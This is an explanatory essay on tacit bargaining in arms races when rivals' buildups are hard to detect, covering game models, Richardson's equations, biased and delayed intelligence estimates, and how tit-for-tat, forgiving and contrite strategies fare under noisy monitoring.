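# Tacit bargaining in arms races when rivals' buildups are hard to detect

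## What tacit bargaining is and how arms races are modelled

An arms race is a long rivalry in which two hostile states keep adding to their weapons, each taking the other's buildup into account. Governments have mostly tried to slow such races by treaty. They can also use tacit bargaining, in which a state builds less than it otherwise would, watches what its rival does, and bases its next move on what it sees.

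Most of the later work uses the definition of tacit bargaining in Downs and Rocke's *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (1987). A state bargains tacitly when it tries to change another state's policy through its own behaviour instead of through formal or informal diplomatic exchanges, and when the result it wants needs some voluntary cooperation from the other side. The first condition separates tacit bargaining from negotiation, and the second separates it from coercion, such as bombing a rival's missile factory, which limits the rival's arsenal without its agreement. Their examples, which come from well outside arms control, are a retaliatory tariff, an army that refrains from using chemical weapons in the hope that the enemy will too, and an indebted government that adopts austerity so that foreign banks keep lending.

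A state that shows restraint is bargaining only when it makes further restraint depend on its rival's response. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, treat unilateral action as a separate strategy. A state may scrap old missiles to save money, or buy fortifications instead of tanks, whatever its rival does. Buying fortifications can still calm the rival. Oye (1985) points out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that a state with mostly defensive weapons has less to gain from a surprise attack, so its rival has less to fear.

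Interest in tacit bargaining grew in the early 1980s because formal talks had been disappointing. The abstract of Downs and Rocke's research grant, in the grants database Grantome, mentions the slow progress and modest results of negotiation. It also mentions the hope that the superpowers might cut nuclear weapons faster by slowing deployments and seeing what happened.

### Garwin's proposal

Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, proposed one such plan at a forum that Harper's magazine published as *Is There A Way Out?* (1985). The United States and the Soviet Union then had roughly 10,000 nuclear weapons each, aimed and ready to fire. Garwin wanted the United States to halve its forces temporarily by sending half its missile submarines to cruise in the Antarctic, piling twenty metres of earth over half its Minuteman missile silos, and mothballing half its strategic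 bombers. It would then invite the Soviet Union to follow within six weeks. If the Soviets did, the cut would become permanent.

The opening move is large but reversible, since crews can dig out a silo and recall a submarine. Garwin also thought the United States could accept the risk, because he believed deterrence requires only a force that can strike back under any circumstances, not a match for every Soviet weapon.

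The plan is only partly tacit. It includes an invitation made in words, and Garwin added that some negotiated arms control would still be necessary, including a stronger treaty on missile defences and a ban on testing nuclear explosives. Downs and Rocke, who cite the plan, allow for such mixtures and say the theory becomes more relevant the more states rely on actions.

Another speaker at the forum, the journalist Gregory Fossedal, argued that the weapons that make a surprise attack pointless tend to be mobile, and that nobody can count mobile weapons reliably, even with inspectors on the ground. He was making a case for missile defences, but the point holds without them. Soviet observers could have seen Garwin's earth-covered silos in satellite photographs, but they would have found it much harder to confirm that half the American submarines were in the Antarctic.

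### Schelling's idea

The economist Thomas Schelling (1960) had introduced the underlying idea a generation earlier in *The Strategy of Conflict*. He argued that most conflicts are bargaining situations, because what each side can get depends on what the other decides to do. The bargaining may be explicit, as when one side offers a concession, or proceed by manoeuvre, as when one side occupies or evacuates territory. Schelling used "tacit bargaining" for cases in which communication is incomplete or impossible. Rivals who are able to communicate can still end up bargaining tacitly, because each may fear that a willingness to talk will look like eagerness, or may distrust any agreement the other signs.

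Two sides that cannot talk can still settle on the same terms by choosing whatever stands out. Schelling tried some puzzles on a few dozen people. When he asked them to name heads or tails, with a prize only if their partner named the same, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When he asked where in New York they would go to meet someone if neither knew the place, most chose Grand Central Station, and almost all picked noon as the time. He found that people often converge on the conspicuous choice even when it suits one of them better than the other. For arms control, this suggests that a tacit limit should be conspicuous, because a rival can recognise a complete halt or a cut by half more easily than a cut of 37 per cent.

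Nobody in the New York puzzle gains by failing to turn up, but a state in an arms race might gain a great deal by appearing to accept a limit and secretly exceeding it. Whether it would gain depends on its preferences, which game models of arms races describe.

### Three games

According to Downs and Rocke, the only formal requirement for an arms race is that each side prefer mutual escalation to reducing alone. Many sets of preferences meet this condition, and the two rivals can have different ones.

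Suppose in each period a state either holds back or builds. The tables below list State A's payoff first and State B's second, and higher payoffs are better. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does best when it builds while the other holds back (5), next best when both hold back (3), worse when both build (1), and worst when it holds back alone (0).

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
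|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, building gives A 5 instead of 3. If B builds, it gives A 1 instead of 0. So A builds whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and both get 1 when they could each have had 3 by holding back. Through tacit bargaining, the rivals try to recover that difference.

The gap does not exist in deadlock. The same four numbers can illustrate deadlock if the two middle outcomes are swapped, so that a state prefers both sides building (3) to both holding back (1).

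| Deadlock | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

In deadlock there is nothing to bargain about, and one state with these preferences is enough to rule out a deal. A single round of deadlock looks exactly like a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, since both sides build in each. Oye recommends that analysts who see conflict suspect deadlock first, asking whether the two sides had any common interest at all before asking why they failed to act on it.

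The stag hunt is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any one of them can catch a rabbit alone. In an arms race modelled this way, mutual restraint is the best outcome for both rivals.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither state wants to build if its rival holds back, but each may build because it fears the other will. With these numbers, if *p* is the probability that B holds back, then A expects 5*p* from holding back and 1 + 2*p* from building, so A should hold back when *p* is above one third. In a stag hunt, mistrust alone can therefore cause an arms race, and reassurance can end it.

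Writers on international crises often use a fourth game, chicken, in which each side would rather give way than have both press on. Chicken does not meet the condition for an arms race, and Downs and colleagues exclude it as too unstable to describe years of continual building.

### Why repetition can sustain restraint

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both states build. But arms races last for years, and a state that builds today may be worse off later as a result.

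Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government gives to a payoff one period away compared with the same payoff now. Suppose the rival holds back until it sees a buildup and then builds for ever. Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Building brings 5 at once and 1 in every later period, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

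and that simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. So a government that values next year's payoff at half or more of this year's has no reason to cheat.

The threshold depends on the rival's response rule, the fixed rule by which it chooses its next move from what it observes. Suppose the rival instead plays tit-for-tat, copying in each period the last move it saw the other side make. A state could then build once, hold back during one period of retaliation, and return to mutual restraint. It would earn 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3 from steady restraint. The gain of 2 now outweighs the loss of 3 in the next period unless δ is at least 2/3, a higher threshold than before because the punishment is milder.

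Cooperation depends on payoffs as well as patience. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that cooperation is more likely when states gain little by exploiting each other and lose little by being exploited, and when mutual restraint is worth much more than mutual building. If building against a restrained rival had a payoff of 4 instead of 5, the threshold under permanent retaliation would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. The payoff of 0 for holding back alone does not affect this threshold, which is calculated for a rival that starts out restrained, but it matters very much once a state doubts that its rival is restrained.

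Oye lists conditions for the argument to work. The states must not know which round will be the last. If they did, each would build in that round, and its rival would expect this and build in the round before, and so on back to the start. Governments rarely know when their dealings with a rival will end, so this condition is easy to meet. The payoffs must also stay much the same from round to round. Oye thinks yearly military budget decisions roughly meet this condition, but a surprise attack does not, because it changes everything that comes after. Leaders must also care about the future, and a politician in a final term may care less about it than one who faces re-election.

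A long future can also make cooperation harder. According to adambrown.info's notes on *Explaining cooperation under anarchy*, the political scientist James Fearon objected in 1998 that states have more reason to hold out for better terms when they expect to live with an arrangement for a long time. The prisoner's dilemma has only one way to cooperate, so it leaves out the haggling over which form of restraint to adopt.

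Recognition, the ability to tell what the other side has done, is the hardest condition to meet in arms control. A threat to match a rival's buildup deters only if the rival expects its buildup to be detected. Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt can see what their partners did, but governments often can't, and Oye notes that the fear of future reprisals fades when governments may miss a violation. Even a government that sees clearly may be slow to respond in kind, because defence planners and arms makers resist cancelling a weapon whatever the rival has just done.

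### Richardson's equations

The other classic approach to arms races has no games in it. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to work on the causes of war while he served with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Florida State University's lecture notes, *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, set out his two equations, in which *x* and *y* are the armament levels of the two nations and *t* is time:

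dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Each nation's armaments grow faster the more its rival has (the terms with *k* and *l*) and slower the more it already has itself, because arms are tiring and expensive to keep up (α and β). The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances, and are negative when a nation is content. The equations have a single point of balance, provided that αβ and *kl* differ, and the balance is stable when

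αβ > kl.

The race settles down if the product of the two nations' weariness exceeds the product of their reactions to each other. If the product of their reactions is larger, any move away from the balance grows. The equations also imply that disarmament by one side cannot last by itself if lx + h is positive, because when *y* is zero the second nation starts to rearm at that rate.

Richardson tested the model on the years before 1914. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. If the two alliances reacted alike, as he assumed, the yearly growth of the total should form a straight line when plotted against the total. The data fit such a line very closely, with a slope of about 0.73 a year, and a positive slope means an unstable race. But the line has only four points, and *The Influence of the Richardson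 Arms Race Model* (Smith 2020) explains that even a perfect fit would be weak evidence that the two sides were reacting to each other. Spending can also grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, or because both are responding to a third. Statistical work since Richardson has found only limited evidence of stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model well from 1962 to 1997, but then the relationship seemed to break down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

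The model leaves out choice and uncertainty, both of which matter for the study of tacit bargaining. Richardson himself called the equations a description of what people would do "if they did not stop to think", whereas a state that bargains has to think about how its next move will affect its rival's. The equation for *x* also uses the true value of *y*, as though each government knew exactly what the other had. Statisticians later added random errors to fit the equations to data, but those errors represent what the analyst cannot explain, not a government's misjudgment of its rival.

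The repeated prisoner's dilemma does model states' choices, but Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that it leaves out the way weapons accumulate from year to year and the option of using them. In his own model, two equal states decide each period whether to build one unit of arms and then whether to attack, and an attacker wins if it has at least *m* times the defender's arms. If conquest is tempting enough and the states are patient enough, both build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. Each state then has the smallest whole number of units above 1/(*m* − 1), which is one unit if an attacker needs three times the defender's arms and three units if it needs one and a half times. The more a state can build before its rival notices, the more arms both need before they can safely stop, even if each always finds out eventually what the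 other has built.

Real governments may never know for certain whether a rival is building up its arms. They rely on estimates, which can show a buildup where there is none or miss one that is under way. A state that responds to every apparent buildup may end restraint that both sides wanted, but it encourages its rival to cheat if it ignores too many. Downs and Rocke's simulations were an early attempt to weigh these risks against each other. They opened the question of which response rule sustains restraint when observations are unreliable.

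## What a state can learn from an unreliable estimate of a rival's forces

Governments estimate a rival's force level from satellite photographs, intercepted messages, budget figures and agents' reports. A simple model of the resulting number is

z = x + b + e,

where *x* is the rival's true force level, *z* is the estimate, *b* is a steady bias that pushes every estimate the same way, and *e* is a random error that averages out to zero. If the evidence arrives late, *x* is the rival's level some months ago instead of today's. The observation error is the whole gap between the estimate and the current true level.

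### Random error, bias and delay

Suppose a rival has 1,000 missile launchers and an observer estimates the number once a quarter. The table shows a year of estimates under different kinds of error. In the last row, the rival has begun to add 40 launchers a quarter, and the observer learns of each new total two quarters late.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average | True level at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
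| **Random error only** | 1,050 | 940 | 1,030 | 980 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Random error and a bias of +100** | 1,150 | 1,040 | 1,130 | 1,080 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| **Delay only** | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,040 | 1,080 | 1,030 | 1,160 |

Averaging *n* independent estimates reduces the typical random error to 1/√*n* of that of a single estimate, so four estimates halve it. But a state that makes one estimate a quarter needs a year to collect four, and the rival may be building during that time. The state can save time by combining independent methods. Three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of 2 are together accurate to within a factor of about 1.5.

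Averaging does not remove the bias of 100. To correct it, the observer has to calibrate the method by testing it on something of known size. Averaging makes the error from delay worse because it includes even older information. The average of 1,030 is further from the truth than the latest reading of 1,080. To reduce this error, the observer can collect information faster and allow for what the rival could have built since it was collected.

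A steady bias in the estimates does less harm to a state that tracks changes in a rival's forces instead of their size, because the bias cancels out when the state subtracts last quarter's estimate from this quarter's. But both estimates also contain random error, and the typical error of the difference is about 1.4 times that of either one. A bias that changes does not cancel out, so if analysts correct an old undercount, the new figure will look like a buildup.

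Nuclear testing provides a real case of bias. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the two governments meant to check each other mainly by measuring seismic waves. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the general form of the equation that links a test's seismic magnitude *M* to its yield *q*:

M = A + B log q + bias correction.

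The constants *A* and *B* came from tests in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. When analysts applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, they estimated 300 kilotons. Like the rock in Alaska, the rock under the Soviet test sites carried waves well, so without a correction the United States would have overestimated Soviet tests too.

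As a remedy, the treaty required each side, when they ratified it, to tell the other the yields of two tests at each testing area. The United States Senate did not approve the treaty until September 1990, but the two governments exchanged the data before then, in June 1988, more than twelve years after the treaty took effect. Even with the best correction, a few Soviet tests appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but van der Vink and Paine found that they all fell within the random scatter expected if the Soviets were complying.

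A state can do some calibration alone, as the Alaskan test shows, but the best data come from the rival. Bias is therefore especially hard to correct for states that communicate only through their actions. Downs and Rocke built a bias into their simulations, and they remark in a note to *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* that a larger bias makes tacit bargaining almost impossible and that assuming a smaller one would be historically naive.

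Delay does more damage when the rival can build faster. A lag of two quarters hides 80 launchers if the rival adds 40 a quarter, and 800 if it adds 400. A state has to learn of a secret buildup within the response window, the time between the start of the buildup and the point at which responding no longer helps. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that each decide whether to pause an AI programme, in a game where a late breakout is irreversible. The paper also notes that if governments discount the future, they need more monitoring to deter cheating, because being caught late matters less to the cheat.

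### Problems of control and problems of perception

A state can also count its rival's weapons correctly and still misjudge what the rival's leaders intended, because a bureaucracy sometimes builds weapons after its leader has ordered restraint. Downs and colleagues called this a problem of control. In a problem of perception, a state does hold back, but its rival believes that it has built more weapons.

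Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the Threshold Test Ban Treaty tolerated one or two slight, unintended breaches of its yield limit a year. This provision became known as the "whoops" clause.

When a problem of control leads a state to build by accident, an apology can restore restraint. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Herrera and Kydd, 2023) describes a rule for this called contrite tit-for-tat. Suppose State B builds by accident and both governments know it. State A builds once as a punishment, B apologizes by not retaliating, and both then return to restraint. The rule did very well in earlier simulations with mistakes of this kind.

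Now suppose B held back but A's analysts report a buildup. A again builds once as punishment. B knows it held back, so it regards A's move as unprovoked and builds in return. By then A has gone back to restraint, so it regards B's buildup as unprovoked too. The two keep punishing each other in turn, because each believes the other was at fault and should accept the punishment without retaliating.

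Herrera and Kydd ran a computer tournament with a 10 per cent chance of each kind of mistake it included. Mutual cooperation paid each player 5 a round and mutual defection paid 2. Contrite tit-for-tat averaged only 2.17 against itself. Their own rule, which returns to cooperation after two rounds of mutual punishment or one exchange of defections, whoever started it, averaged 3.89. But players in this tournament never mistook a defection for cooperation, whereas real monitors sometimes miss buildups, which makes forgiveness riskier.

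B could still end a misunderstanding with a compensating gesture, such as opening the suspected site to visitors or dismantling a few launchers. But B would have to know what A thought it had seen, and be willing to make a concession over something it had not done, even though the gesture might look like a confession.

Sometimes the two sides agree on the facts but not on whether they amount to a breach. Herrera and Kydd imagine an agreement to stop at 1,000 warheads. It would allow a rise from 990 to 1,000 but not one from 1,000 to 1,010, though there is almost no military difference between them. An observer whose estimates are typically off by 50 could not tell the two rises apart.

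### Public signals and private estimates

B often cannot know what A has seen, because governments keep most intelligence estimates secret. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) compares three arrangements. Under perfect monitoring, each player sees what the other did. Under public monitoring, both see the same unreliable signals about each other's moves. Under private monitoring, each sees only its own unreliable signal about the other.

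Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests is partly public and partly private. Stations all over the world can record a 150-kiloton explosion, but the United States kept its values of *A* and *B* secret, so Soviet scientists could record the same waves without knowing what yield the Americans had inferred from them.

Two rivals who see the same public signals can follow a common rule, such as building for one year after any bad signal and then stopping. When signals are private, neither rival knows when the other thinks a punishment has begun. Suppose A is certain that B is holding back, and expects B to retaliate if it sees A build. Any bad signal A receives must then be a mistake. B does not know that A received it, so A does best to ignore it. But if B can count on A to ignore bad signals, B is free to build. In theory, rivals with private signals can sustain restraint only if their responses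 are partly random, with the odds set so that neither side gains by cheating.

People can cooperate even when they have unreliable information about each other's actions. Aoyagi and colleagues had 206 subjects play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. Some saw their partner's actual choices, while others saw signals that were wrong 10 per cent of the time, which were either public (seen by both players) or private (seen by only one). In the last four games of each session, subjects cooperated 46 per cent of the time when they saw actual choices, 58 per cent with public signals and 46 per cent with private signals. The private rate did not differ significantly from either of the others. With both public and private signals, subjects using the most common cooperative strategies did not punish their partner after a single signal of defection. Once subjects had begun to punish, those with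 private signals were less forgiving than those with public ones.

Subjects in Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment could learn more easily than governments can, because after every game they saw the complete history of both players' moves and signals. A government may wait decades for its rival's archives to open, and they may never open.

### What an alarm is worth

For some decisions, a government needs to know only whether its rival has built up its forces. Monitoring can raise a false alarm or miss a real buildup. If analysts lower the threshold for an alarm, they miss fewer buildups but get more false alarms.

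Suppose a monitor flags 80 per cent of buildups and also flags 10 per cent of the periods in which the rival builds nothing. The chance that a flag is genuine depends on *p*, the probability that the observer gave to a buildup before the flag appeared. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

P(buildup | flag) = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)).

A monitor might detect 80 per cent of a rival's buildups and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the periods without one. If the rival builds in 200 of 1,000 periods, the monitor flags 160 of those and 80 of the other 800, so about 67 per cent of its flags are correct. If the rival builds in only 50 periods, the monitor flags 40 of those and 95 of the other 950, so only about 30 per cent of its flags are correct.

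States with different prior beliefs can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same photograph. One government may conclude that the rival has probably cheated, while its ally concludes that the photograph is probably misleading. This can make a misunderstanding harder to clear up, because a rival that knows it is innocent may take an accusation as proof of bad faith even when the accuser's evidence reasonably supported it.

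More evidence brings the two states' estimates closer together. Each flag multiplies the odds of a buildup by 8, the ratio of 80 per cent to 10 per cent. After a second, independent flag for the same period, the suspicious state puts the probability of a buildup at 94 per cent and the trusting state puts it at 77 per cent. A period without a flag is evidence of restraint, and it lowers the suspicious state's estimate for that period from 20 to about 5 per cent, which is where the trusting state began.

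These calculations assume that the monitor's errors are independent. Two photographs of the same decoy provide little more information than one, and a rival with a good hiding place may escape detection year after year.

Error rates can also change without the observer knowing. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a race between technologies that help a state build nuclear weapons in secret and technologies that help others detect them. Detection starts ahead in the model, but the paper argues that AI could change both sides of the race quickly and unpredictably. If the monitor in the example caught only half of all buildups, the suspicious state should still see a 12 per cent chance of a buildup after a period without a flag, but a government that trusted the old detection rate would put the chance at 5 per cent.

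### How much, whether on purpose, and what for

Even when a state is sure that its rival has built more weapons, it still needs to know whether the rival's leaders intended the buildup and what the weapons are for. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, tested how much it helps to know whether a move was deliberate. Their subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each move had a one-in-eight chance of being switched to its opposite. The table gives the share of moves in which subjects chose to cooperate.

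| | Small gains from cooperation | Large gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors, intentions hidden** | 32% | 59% |
| **Errors, intentions visible** | 60% | 75% |
| **No errors** | 49% | 78% |

When subjects could see what their partners had meant to do, they cooperated about as much as subjects in games without errors. When a partner's actual move differed from the intended one, subjects matched the intended move 82 per cent of the time.

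Governments cannot observe a rival's intentions directly. A satellite can photograph a new missile silo but not the order to build it, and a state that built one deliberately has good reason to say it was an accident. Downs and colleagues treat such strategic misrepresentation as a separate source of uncertainty, alongside imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control.

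The purpose of a rival's weapons is harder still to judge, because a rival that plans to attack and one that fears attack may build the same ones. Suppose an aggressive rival would build them with probability 0.9 and a frightened one with probability 0.8. If a state thought the two equally likely and then counted the new weapons perfectly, it should raise its estimate of the probability that the rival is aggressive only from 50 to 53 per cent.

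## Tit-for-tat applied to force levels

*The Geometry of the Arms Race* (Steven Brams, Morton Davis and Philip Straffin, 1979) presents an early model of arms races under imperfect intelligence. It treats the superpower rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side can detect the other's choice with a given probability and cooperates only if it detects cooperation. A state facing such a rival may have reason to hold back even in a single round, if the rival's intelligence is good enough.

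The accuracy required is easiest to find when only one side does the detecting. Suppose State A watches State B and has promised to match whatever it sees. Write *T* for the payoff from building alone, *R* for mutual restraint, *P* for mutual building and *S* for holding back alone. In the example used so far these are 5, 3, 1 and 0. A reads B's choice correctly with probability *q*. If B holds back, it expects

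qR + (1 − q)S,

and if B builds, it expects

qP + (1 − q)T.

When A reads B correctly, B gains R − P by holding back. When A misreads B, B loses T − S by holding back. Restraint therefore pays when

q ≥ (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)),

which comes to 5/7, or about 0.71, with the payoffs above.

Brams and Kilgour (2012), in *Inducible Games*, derive the same formula and get a threshold of 3/4, because they use payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. They also allow for a monitor that recognises restraint and buildups with different probabilities. If *p* is the chance that A recognises restraint and *q* the chance that it recognises a buildup, B should hold back when

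p(R − S) + q(T − P) ≥ T − S,

or 3*p* + 4*q* ≥ 5 with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of buildups and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of quiet periods passes this test, with a total of 5.9. If it caught only half of all buildups, the total would be 4.7 and B would do better to build.

B must also know how good A's intelligence is and believe A's promise. B has reason to doubt the promise, because A would do better to build once it sees that B is holding back. A even gains when it mistakes B's restraint for a buildup, because it then builds against a restrained rival and gets a payoff of 5 instead of 3. Brams and Kilgour point out that A therefore has no incentive to recognise restraint more reliably than it must to keep B cooperating.

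The threshold rises steeply if B barely prefers mutual restraint to mutual building. With payoffs of 4, 3.1, 3 and 1, A would have to be right 97 per cent of the time. Brams and Kilgour applied the model to Israel's 2012 threat to attack Iran's nuclear facilities. They concluded that no intelligence could be accurate enough for the threat to work if Iran would rather develop weapons and be attacked than forgo weapons and avoid an attack.

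### What one false alarm does

In repeated play, a state no longer needs to make a promise, because its rival can see how it has behaved and respond in the next period. Tit-for-tat became the best-known rule for such games after it won computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. The programs in those tournaments knew exactly what their opponents had done. In the table below, two states, A and B, play tit-for-tat with one mistake. Both hold back in year 2, but A's analysts wrongly report a buildup by B.

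| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's move** | Holds back | Holds back | Builds | Holds back | Builds | Holds back |
| **B's move** | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back | Builds | Holds back | Builds |
| **A's payoff** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **B's payoff** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

From year 3 the two states take turns to build, and each averages a payoff of 2.5 a year instead of 3. If A's analysts raise a second false alarm by misreading B's restraint in year 5, both states build in year 6, A because of the alarm and B because A built in year 5. Each then sees the other building, and if neither ever misses a buildup, both build for ever and get 1 a year. If each state has a 10 per cent chance a year of mistaking restraint for a buildup, the first year of mutual building comes after about 15 years on average, compared with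 about 150 years if the chance is 1 per cent.

Missed buildups give the two states a way out. Suppose that errors occur in both directions at the same rate *e*. Under tit-for-tat, A's move is a copy of B's last move, which was a copy of A's move before that, and each copying has the same chance of going wrong. After *n* periods the probability that a state is holding back is

1/2 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ/2,

which approaches one half for any constant error rate above zero and below one half. The two states' moves are independent of each other, so in the long run all four outcomes are equally common and each state averages (3 + 5 + 1 + 0)/4, or 2.25. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives the same average, which two states would also get by tossing coins. More accurate monitoring only delays the decline. The probability of holding back falls to about three quarters after 3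 periods if the error rate is 10 per cent, and after about 34 if it is 1 per cent.

If buildups are missed at rate *m* and false alarms occur at rate *f*, each state holds back in a share *m*/(*m* + *f*) of periods. With 20 per cent missed and 10 per cent false alarms, the states hold back two thirds of the time and receive an average payoff of 2.56. If their intelligence agencies then cut missed buildups to 5 per cent but could not reduce false alarms, the states would hold back only one third of the time and their average payoff would fall to 1.89. So two states that stick to tit-for-tat can be worse off because they got better at detecting buildups. A state that is worried about deliberate cheating still has good reason to want better detection.

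Signorino's *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty* (1996) found this trade-off in simulations with a wider range of strategies. When errors turned cooperation into defection, strategies that retaliated readily fell into alternating retaliation or permanent defection. Errors that turned defection into cooperation helped forgiving strategies escape both patterns, but also exposed them to exploitation. Contrite tit-for-tat was generally among the best performers.

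### Forgiveness, delay and contrition

One repair is to forgive at random. A state still answers restraint with restraint, but after it sees a buildup it holds back anyway with probability *g*. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that some generosity of this kind restores cooperation without inviting exploitation. His formula for the highest safe value is

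g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

The first term guards against a rival that cheats once. Such a rival gains 2 by building and then loses 3 in the next period if the other state retaliates. Its expected loss is 3(1 − *g*), which covers the gain only if *g* is at most 1/3. The second term guards against a rival that builds all the time. It gets 5 when forgiven and 1 when not, and this averages more than 3 if *g* is above 1/2. The lower limit applies, so a state can forgive one observed buildup in three. (The encyclopedia's text gives 25 per cent for these payoffs, but the formula it prints gives a third.)

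If the false alarm rate is 10 per cent and no buildups are missed, two states that forgive a third of apparent buildups have a long-run average payoff of 2.81. Under strict tit-for-tat, their average would fall to 1.

But Molander's formula holds only when next year's payoff counts as much as this year's and errors are very rare. A government that gives next year's payoff a weight of 0.9 can safely forgive only about a quarter of observed buildups. Frequent errors also lower the limit, because a rival that builds may escape notice and one that holds back may face retaliation anyway. If 10 per cent of observations are wrong in each direction, the safe rate of forgiveness falls to about one in six. Poor monitoring therefore makes forgiveness more necessary but also more dangerous. When observations are no better than chance, a state cannot influence its rival and does best to build.

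*When in Doubt* (Bendor, Kramer and Stout, 1991) reports a computer tournament with noisy observations in which tit-for-tat scored rather poorly, while strategies that cooperated more than their partners scored well.

A state can also wait for a second observed buildup in a row before it retaliates, a rule known as tit-for-two-tats. If false alarms occur independently in 10 per cent of quiet periods, two in a row occur only 1 per cent of the time. In a tournament described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where each move had a 10 per cent chance of reversal, tit-for-tat finished sixth out of 21, behind tit-for-two-tats and two versions of a program that estimated how strongly its opponent responded to its moves. Those two versions had ranked near the bottom third in Axelrod's tournaments, which had no errors.

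A rival can easily exploit tit-for-two-tats by building every other year. It never triggers retaliation, and its payoff alternates between 5 and 3, for an average of 4. The rule also delays every justified response by one period, which may be too long for a state with a short response window.

Contrite tit-for-tat lets a state make amends for an accidental buildup. A state following it builds only when its rival alone is in bad standing. Both states begin in good standing. A state falls into bad standing if it builds, unless it is punishing a rival that was alone in bad standing, and it returns to good standing by holding back.

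Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity and contrition with a third strategy, Pavlov, in which a player switches its move whenever its last payoff was low. The errors in their study affected players' moves, not their observations of each other's moves. According to Herrera and Kydd, generosity and contrition both coped well with these errors, and contrition did better when the error rate was above 1 per cent.

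Contrition still fails after a false alarm because each state believes it has been in good standing all along, so neither thinks it owes the other a round of restraint.

### Ending a dispute without settling who started it

Herrera and Kydd designed their tournament to find rules that restore cooperation even when the two sides never agree on what happened. Each of nine strategies played 50 games of 200 rounds against every strategy, including itself. The payoffs were 6, 5, 2 and 1. The table gives average scores per round when each intended act of cooperation had a 10 per cent chance of becoming a defection, and each actual act of cooperation had a 10 per cent chance of looking like a defection to the other player. The last column gives the score of an opponent that always defects.

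| Strategy | Rule | Score against itself | Constant defector's score against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contrite tit-for-tat** | Punishes only a player in bad standing | 2.17 | 2.03 |
| **Forgiving tit-for-tat** | Forgives 5% of defections at random | 2.52 | 2.20 |
| **Tit-for-two-tats** | Retaliates after two defections in a row | 3.53 | 2.03 |
| **Cooperate After Mutual Punishment** | Retaliates if exploited, but cooperates after a round in which both defected | 3.46 | 3.72 |
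| **Don't Look Back in Anger** | Retaliates if exploited, but cooperates after an exchange of defections or two rounds of mutual defection | 3.89 | 3.18 |
| **Grim** | Defects for ever after one defection | 2.03 | 2.02 |
| **Bad tit-for-tat** | Plays tit-for-tat but cheats 5% of the time | 2.06 | 2.03 |
| **Alternate** | Cooperates and defects in turn | 3.24 | 3.71 |
| **Always defect** | Defects in every round | 2.00 | 2.00 |

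Scoring well against itself does a strategy little good if a defector can score even more against it. A constant defector earns 3.72 against Cooperate After Mutual Punishment, more than that strategy earns against itself. Don't Look Back in Anger and tit-for-two-tats don't have this problem.

Herrera and Kydd then let the strategies compete for 1,000 generations, with those that scored close to the leader becoming more common. With both error rates at 10 per cent, Don't Look Back in Anger became the most common strategy, while tit-for-two-tats and Cooperate After Mutual Punishment kept substantial shares. When Herrera and Kydd varied the two rates separately from 0 to 15 per cent, Don't Look Back in Anger came first in most combinations. Tit-for-two-tats often won when moves rarely went wrong, and Cooperate After Mutual Punishment won in two combinations with very high rates of both errors.

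The tournament was not a fair test of random forgiveness, though, because its forgiving strategy let only 5 per cent of defections pass, whereas Molander's formula gives a limit of 75 per cent for these payoffs. A calculation with the tournament's payoffs and 10 per cent error rates suggests that players who forgave half of the defections they saw would average about 4.0 against each other, slightly more than the winner's 3.89. A constant defector would earn about 3.6 against them. The same method gives about 2.5 for players who forgive 5 per cent, which agrees with the published score.

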